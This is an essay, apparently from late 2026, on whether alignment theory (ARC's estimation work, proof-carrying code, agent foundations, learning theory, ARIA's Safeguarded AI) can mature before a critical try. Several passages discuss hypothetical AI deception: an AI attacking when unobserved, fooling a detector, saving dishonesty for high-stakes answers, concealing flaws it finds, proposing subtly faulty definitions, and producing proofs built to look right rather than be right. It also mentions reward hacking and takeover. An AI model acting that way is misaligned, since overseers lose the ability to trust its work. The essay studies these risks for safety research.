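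ARC compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. That is much harder, because the complicated dependencies that the method leaves out can become important during training. By late 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last set of weights is trained, but it had not solved even that case.

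ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows roughly how far theory is from explaining learned networks. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers can fully explain a network with 10 weights that handles two numbers, including why it fails about once in 13,000 tries. They more or less understand one with 32 weights that handles three. The next one they studied closely has 432 weights, which still makes it billions of times smaller than leading language models. It handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 internal units do, but the rest are too entangled. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling in estimating the network's accuracy.

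*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the new methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the networks are untrained. It offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods and encourages contestants to use language models, partly because language models are well suited to improving a measurable score.

Paul Christiano, who in 2022 had defended learning from weaker systems, returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, published that year, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and called ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He no longer counts on the breakdown to show researchers what to do. He thinks the only interesting difference between an AI that hacks Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the American government may be how capable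 they are.

Christiano describes the approach as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of networks on which to test a conjecture of this kind. The second bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually quick for alignment theory. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

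Even complete success would not provide a proof of safety. The accuracy ARC hopes for is an average over the randomness in training, so an estimate could still be wrong for a particular network. Developers would also need a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and ARC acknowledges that an AI cleverer than the detector could fool it, though ARC has separate ideas for dealing with this. Still, a decent estimate of how often an AI would attack in situations that nobody can safely create would be far better than anything developers have now.

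### Programs that come with proofs

Another way to deal with unreadable weights, proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro, is to have the network write proof-carrying code instead of acting directly. A program then runs only if its proof passes a check.

Programs are much easier to prove things about than weights. The task that gave Gross and colleagues so much trouble is a beginner's exercise in ordinary code:

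1. The program remembers the first number in the list.
2. It reads the other numbers in turn. Whenever one is larger than the number it remembers, it remembers the new one instead.
3. At the end it gives the number it remembers.

After reading the first number, the program has stored the largest number so far. If that is true at any point, it is still true after the next number, because the program keeps the larger of the stored number and the new one. So it is true at the end of a list of any length. This proof guarantees the correct answer for infinitely many lists, while the short proofs about the networks guaranteed about 70% accuracy on lists of four. It works because the program repeats the same simple step, and training doesn't usually produce weights with such a pattern.

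Vericoding means writing code along with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A benchmark from late 2025 contains 12,504 specifications in three programming languages. General-purpose language models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a version of Rust) and 27% in Lean. The sets of problems differ, so the figures don't compare the languages directly. But Dafny and Verus come with software that fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to supply more of it. On the older and simpler task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

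The models did much worse when they also had to write the specification. On VerifyThisBench, another 2025 benchmark, they started from a plain-language description, and even strong models such as o3-mini passed less than 4% of the time. All these scores are old for this field, and AI agents have since written and verified lean-zip, a file-compression program. The effort of writing proofs is therefore becoming a weak objection to this approach for ordinary software, although someone still has to get the specification right.

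### Where learning does best

A more serious objection is that explicit programs can't compete where people most want to use AI. Despite decades of trying, nobody knows how to write ordinary code that recognises a pedestrian, translates a novel or holds a conversation as well as a network does. Developers who let only verified programs act would have to give up many of AI's most valuable uses, while their competitors might keep them.

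AlgZoo offers some support, on a very small scale, for Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that AI could rewrite networks' methods as code. After ARC's researchers understood part of the 432-weight network, they built a somewhat larger one by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. On lists of three numbers, their hand-built network reached 99.99%, compared with 98.5%. But any programmer could already write code to find the second-largest number in a list. The result suggests that where a neat method exists, people who understand it can build a more accurate network than training produces, but it leaves open whether such a method exists for translation or conversation.

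Developers can also keep the network and verify a program that checks its output. If the network proposes a railway timetable, a simple program can check that no two trains ever use the same track at the same time. Developers don't need to understand how the network works inside, because the program rejects any timetable that breaks this rule. This approach resembles the backup controllers that engineers already use, and it suits any task where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check.

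When a system relies on a learned network for recognition, proving it safe still requires proving something about the network's weights. A car's program can come with a proof that the car brakes whenever its camera network detects a pedestrian, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will detect a pedestrian who is there. The designers could avoid this problem by having the car brake for anything solid that its radar detects, but it would then sometimes stop for rubbish on the road.

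The objection limits the method but doesn't defeat it. A verified program can do or check much useful work, including a lot of software work. It can't do or check open-ended research or advice, and an AI that does the research or gives the advice might be in the best position to take over.

### Whether agent foundations makes contact

Agent foundations faces a different version of the objection. Its theorems are mostly about agents that know all of logic or have an explicit utility function, and a trained network may resemble neither. In the subtitle of his August 2025 post *Agent foundations*, Altair describes the work as "not really math, not really science". He wants to understand agents in the real world, but he works almost entirely by proving theorems and finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would help.

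He gives two main reasons. First, powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to see what it does would be far too dangerous. Second, he thinks researchers already have the facts they need but haven't understood them, as was once true of computation. Alan Turing worked out the general theory of computing machines in 1936, without experiments and before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Researchers likewise developed much of the theory of quantum computing before they had the machines.

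In the longest reply, an anonymous critic pointed out that theorists can already study two kinds of partial agent, people and current AI models. The critic asked why anyone would trust a theory about the first dangerous AI if it doesn't apply to either of these. The critic also quoted Soares, who expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate part that contains the goal. If he is right, a theory of neatly structured agents may not apply when people need it.

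The critic also thought the comparison with computing was misleading, because people remember the few pieces of abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and computation may have been unusually easy to define. Another reader defended pure thought by listing successes such as Einstein's thought experiments and information theory, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that Einstein's ideas were accepted because other scientists later tested them.

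A second critic compared the field to string theory, a branch of physics that studies energies far beyond the reach of any experiment, and complained that the field had never connected its idealised models to real systems. Altair replied that the critic had misunderstood his aim, which is to develop a theory of what agency is that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The critic then asked to see some of those predictions.

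One researcher offered as an example his prediction that language models would be fairly good, without extra training, at continuing sequences drawn from the distribution in Solomonoff's ideal theory of prediction. An experiment apparently supported this, but he called the connection very loose. The prediction also concerns how networks learn patterns, not the central questions of agent foundations, which are about goals, trust and self-modification.

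Altair's two positions are hard to reconcile. In the post he writes that experiments on existing models would be useless to him because those models don't show the phenomenon he studies, but a theory that makes predictions about existing models would need such experiments. The most charitable reading is that he doesn't have the theory yet and so has nothing to test. That is a reasonable stage of research, and Turing's work went through it too. But until there are predictions, nobody outside the field can tell whether a theory is nearly ready or will never apply.

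### A theory of training

Learning theory uses mathematics to predict what the procedures used to train real networks will produce. It falls between the AI companies' experiments and agent foundations, which studies ideal agents. Researchers can check its predictions on small networks straight away. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes learning theory in its Alignment Project, which supports alignment research.

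AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the basic problem in a way that applies to a single critical try. Training examples fix a network's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, and infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. Which function the network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its design, training procedure and the order of its data. In the worst case, these biases favour an AI that behaves perfectly in training and pursues harmful goals afterwards.

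AISI wants theory that can predict which choices make this more likely, so that developers can intervene during a training run as well as examine the finished model. Its open questions include how quickly further training erodes a model's safety constraints, and whether a few measurable quantities can describe how a model with billions of weights changes during training. It also asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, rather than about "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors".

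Some proposed training schemes come with proofs that an AI will be honest on average, in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in 10,000 and the AI answers a million questions a day, about 100 answers a day could be dishonest, and a hostile AI might save its dishonesty for the question that matters most. As part of its agenda, AISI therefore asks whether developers can limit what a system can do in the cases the proof doesn't cover, or let it decline to answer without losing the guarantee.

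Dunbar's work on wide networks is a recent example of what theory can already show. Suppose two unrelated inputs go into a very wide layer with random weights. Because ReLU never gives a negative number, the two sets of results overlap, and the next layer's outputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32. Shifting the function so that its average is zero removes the correlation. Dunbar uses such networks as a baseline in which outputs are nearly independent, so any striking regularity in them would call for an explanation.

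This is exact, and anyone can check it on a laptop, but it describes untrained networks. AISI itself notes a significant gap between the training setups that theorists study and those that companies use, and lists standard engineering practices that nobody can fully explain.

Anthropic's experiments provide a good target for theories of how networks learn. Training Claude on advice about ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour much more efficiently than training it on examples that closely resembled the test, and nobody can fully explain why. A theory that could predict such a result beforehand, and then predict the next one in a larger model, would be useful at the critical try even if it never proved any network safe.

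## Whether theory can arrive in time

Before AI systems could prove hard theorems, MIRI concluded that its own theory would come too late for the critical try. Fast progress in AI brings that try closer but gives theorists much stronger tools. Whether theory can be ready in time depends on which effect is larger.

### How events overtook Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the British government. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, directed the programme from its start in mid-2024. It had three strands. Mathematicians would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would get £18 million to develop the machine learning needed to use those tools. Other teams would test the tools and the machine learning together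 on problems such as running electricity networks and clinical trials.

The programme also had a political aim, included in its first thesis from early 2024. Successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper, a verified system that releases the AI's output only if it meets a safety guarantee.

ARIA stopped the £18 million strand in November 2025, when applications were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant, because he had come to expect general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

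ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, which it had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general chat service. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that fast progress had falsified the plan's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. If such AI was openly available, people could avoid the gatekeeper.

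Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper is now less likely. She focuses instead on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where AI agents would write software along with proofs that it is secure. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration had been a formally verified firewall, because power grids and water systems now use the open internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires. ARIA now accepts proposals for such software year-round. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each system they build.

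Because of fast progress, ARIA no longer had to pay for AI that could write proofs, since companies were building it anyway. But fast progress hurt the other half of the plan, because a consensus on gatekeepers required years of demonstrations and persuasion that better models didn't speed up. Well-defended networks could still delay the critical try, but ARIA has stopped counting on having a gatekeeper in place by then.

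### The proofs of 2026

The same progress transformed mathematics within a year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that in February 2026, AI systems solved more than half of ten research problems set by a project called First Proof. The organisers choose problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In October they ran a stricter test, in which experts graded the answers and wrong ones lost points. According to First Proof (2026), the best system solved nine of the ten problems within a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, at a cost of $36. In a test in June, OpenAI's model had solved five at a cost of $117.

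Other projects formalized older proofs, which means rewriting them in a language such as Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after more than 350 years of failed attempts. Anthropic announced on 4 September 2026 that its Claude models had taken 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof. Anthropic's walk-through dates the run to 7–17 August.

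Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. An Anthropic researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them which part to do next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which others, so each agent could see what to prove next.

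The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, and about 100 mathematicians needed some 15,000 pages to prove that nothing is missing from the list. On 3 September, Han Yangmei (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that a team based at Tsinghua University had spent seven months using AI to formalize four important theorems from the proof. One of the researchers thought a complete formalization was still very far off. Less than eight weeks later, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) announced one. Staff at the company Axiom Math had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce it.

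AI also proved many new theorems. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes that day as possibly the biggest in the history of mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, was proved soon afterwards. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the share of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis, and according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news feed, they have also posted a proof in Lean.

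Anyone who estimated in 2024 how long alignment theory would take had to guess how fast people could prove things. Those estimates are now out of date. How much they should change depends on how much of the work is proving things.

### What is still expensive

The agents that worked on Fermat's theorem started from a proof that people already understood. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million over five years to formalize a more modern proof. After running the checks on Anthropic's version himself, he wrote in his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He was impressed only that machines could now do such work at all.

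Axiom's agents also began with a plan, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint the company gave them. But their work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, including a problem in the argument for one important theorem, which the new proof avoids by taking another route. The ability to find and work around such problems could be very useful in alignment theory, where few people have the time or training to check each other's proofs.

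OpenAI's model did find new proofs, but people had posed the problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things. They wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them. They also found that AI systems did best on problems that resembled published results. For example, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting an earlier proof. Agent foundations has far fewer published proofs to adapt.

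A discovery from October 2025 shows how AI and people can share this work. Five mathematicians wanted examples with large values of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain networks of card shuffles. They had AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, search for them overnight. They examined the resulting program and found that it built high-dimensional cubes inside a structure that mathematicians had studied for 50 years without noticing the cubes. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," one of them told Quanta Magazine. The mathematicians recognised what was interesting about the examples it produced.

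The best-known results in agent foundations needed a lot of this kind of judgement. The algebra behind utility indifference takes one line, but it was harder to notice that the agent would have no reason to spare the messenger. A strong AI prover could probably have found many of the theorems about logical induction, but somebody first had to think of treating beliefs as market prices.

A simple formula shows why this matters for the deadline. Suppose a theory needs T more years of work, a fraction f of that work is proving stated theorems, and AI makes proving s times faster. If the rest takes as long as before, the theory will be ready after

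T × (1 − f + f/s) years.

The table uses T = 25, an invented figure.

| Share of the work that is proving | Years needed if AI proves 100 times faster | Years needed if proofs take no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| 65% | 8.9 | 8.75 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The two right-hand columns are almost the same, so once AI proves theorems 100 times faster than people, further speedup hardly helps. If dangerous AI is nine years away, the theory will be ready in time only if proving makes up at least about 65% of the work. If AI also speeds up its own development and shortens the nine years to three, proving has to make up about 89%.

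Nobody has measured this share for any part of alignment theory, and it probably varies a lot. ARC's work on estimating what networks do has a precise target, so AI can try thousands of methods and see which ones work. Agent foundations has less precise targets, because its researchers are still looking for many of the definitions they need. The formula also assumes that AI gives no help with the conceptual part, which may not stay true for long.

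### AI on alignment theory itself

The most detailed answer to the forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (March 2026) came from a colleague of David Lorell, who works on natural latents. The colleague wrote that Lorell gave problems to language models about once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything new they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding sentences that made no sense.

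Later comments cover newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Coding had become dramatically faster even before Fable, which helps with experiments. One user had noticed no significant difference on theory but said they had tested it lazily. In the group that works with Lorell, the new models were clearly better at what the older ones already did fairly well, but it was still unclear whether they helped with new theory. This is one small group's experience from before GPT-6, but these researchers had tried AI on real problems in the field almost every day.

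A more positive sign is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), posted in October, which studies how someone can end up in a bad pattern of behaviour with their own future selves, even if they value the future consistently. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI. The subject is closer to agent foundations than anything in the First Proof tests, though a person chose it. No AI result has yet settled any of the field's central questions, such as how to write a goal that makes an agent accept being switched off.

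Demski thought AI could help with tiling, his work on when an agent can trust its successors, if it were less inclined to make up false proofs. He found models worse than useless for this because their output was geared so heavily towards looking right at the expense of being right. He suspected that they already had much of the ability needed to help, but that people couldn't get at it. Abouzaid and colleagues saw the same fault in June. Referees complained that AI solutions covered the routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed results.

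A false proof can still be useful to someone who can check it. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT on a problem in optimization that had been open for 42 years. It kept giving him wrong proofs, but he saved the correct steps and fed them back in. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Ryu was an expert, though, and a theorist with less time or skill could easily have accepted one of the wrong proofs.

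Proof checkers now automate much of Ryu's job. Lean rejects a proof that glosses over its hardest step, however persuasive the surrounding text. Anthropic has found that Claude also seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs while it works. The newer models make fewer mistakes even without a checker. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of its 372 results and repaired another 14, less than 5% in total.

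Apart from the bugs in its checker, Lean had a bug in how it handled text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where Lean's mathematical definition of a text operation gave an empty result, while its compiled code gave the whole text. Anything can be proved from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug affected only proofs that rely on compiled code, and Lean lists that reliance as an extra assumption when a user checks which axioms a proof uses. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not rely on compiled code.

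So proof checkers have largely resolved Demski's worry for theorems that people can state in Lean. They can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim. Anthropic could compare its version of Fermat's theorem with the one in Lean's standard library. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of its results, and somebody has to compare each formal statement with the original problem. These comparisons are feasible because the original problems exist and experts agree on what they mean. Agent foundations has no agreed definition of "trust" or "corrigible" to compare a formal statement with.

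For example, an AI might prove in Lean that every successor that passes a certain test will keep its off-switch working. If no successor could pass the test, the theorem is true but worthless. A careful reader would spot this flaw, but a definition can also fail in a few strange cases that nobody has thought of.

Proofs that nobody reads suit guaranteed-safe AI better than agent foundations. Guaranteed-safe AI needs a valid proof and a good specification, and it doesn't matter if the proof runs to 13 million lines. But agent foundations aims to make researchers less confused. Physics World reports that the mathematician David Bessis, who calls some automatic formalization "AI slop", doubts that people will learn much from it. If he is right, researchers could end up with thousands of correct theorems about agents and still not know what to tell the engineers who build them.

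### Leaving a theory half finished

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that none of this makes slow theoretical work pointless. If a line of research would take people decades, and AI able to do research will exist in a few years, people won't finish the work first, but AIs might finish it for them. People can direct those AIs better if they already understand the subject. A half-finished theory lets them ask for something specific, while without one they would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what is worth studying. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory.

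One reader replied that AIs would work on the theory only if they were willing to or somebody told them to, and that they would probably ignore a field that the heads of their companies didn't respect. Another thought company leaders hardly mattered, because outside researchers could use models almost as good. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI could do research.

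Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic used an unreleased model and about six billion tokens of output for Fermat's theorem, which few outsiders could afford. But its researchers formalized a well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days using three consumer subscriptions, and GPT-6 Astra's seven First Proof solutions cost less than a textbook. A small group of theorists can therefore afford plenty of automated proving. They may have more trouble getting the best models, because companies don't release them right away.

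The main objection is that if only a few years remain, theory takes time that theorists could spend testing and monitoring existing models, or working on policy. One critic guessed that short timelines make long-term theory about ten times less useful, but didn't explain the figure. The critic also thought a flawed theory could do harm by leading future AIs in the wrong direction, and suspected that theorists were looking for reasons to keep doing work they already liked.

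This objection is strong against some kinds of theoretical work and weak against others. It makes little sense for a person to spend two years on a proof that AI might soon find in an afternoon. But in the March discussion, AI did badly at finding good definitions and precise questions whose answers would matter, and nobody yet knows how to test that ability. Nesov's argument also depends on people supplying these definitions and questions. One reader suggested putting off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier. Another thought people should concentrate on ways of checking whether an approach is any good, so that they can safely hand it over to AI.

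Nesov's argument also gives theorists a reason to publish, because a later AI can't continue research it never sees. MIRI has kept most of its work from 2017 to 2020 secret.

### Trusting an AI about trust

The most hostile reply to Nesov began with the observation that the AI that people want as a research assistant is itself misaligned. If people use an AI to find out what makes an AI trustworthy, they seem to need to know this before they can rely on its answer.

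Proof checkers partly solve this circularity, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Counterexamples can also be checked without trusting their source. If a hostile AI had pointed out that utility indifference can give an agent a reason to get itself shut down, people could have confirmed it with a little arithmetic. Researchers can therefore use untrusted AIs to search for counterexamples to every definition they propose.

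But an AI's failure to report a flaw proves much less, because a hostile AI might find one and keep it to itself, leaving people to think their definition had survived a hard test. It might also suggest a definition that works in every familiar case but fails in one the AI expects to meet later. Ammann acknowledges in her thesis that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She is funding tools that help people audit these, such as by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She leaves open whether to expect leading models to remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

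Today's AIs are presumably too weak to take over, so people can survive any direct harm from relying on them too much. But a mistake in a theory can stay hidden. If researchers in 2027 accept a subtly wrong definition from such an AI, they might not discover the mistake until a much stronger system acts on it at the critical try.

Demski argues that if researchers could state the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI, developers would have a formal target to aim at. He rejects the idea that his work on tiling was meant to let an AI solve its own alignment problem. The definition of justified trust is the part of the theory that people should be least willing to delegate. They could let AI prove the theorems, but they would need to understand and accept the definition themselves, preferably before they hand over much else.

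### How much time a delay buys

Theorists could also get more time if companies slowed down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

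That is about 6% of the delay. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its decision doesn't bind any other company. Two or three days is about as long as Claude agents on those three consumer subscriptions needed to formalize one theorem, but it is very little time for people to work out what "corrigible" should mean.

A pause that covered every leading developer would presumably gain much more per week. It would also be worth more to theorists now than when MIRI first called for a halt, as long as they could keep using existing models. They would have strong AI provers throughout, and the critical try would not get closer while they worked on the definitions.
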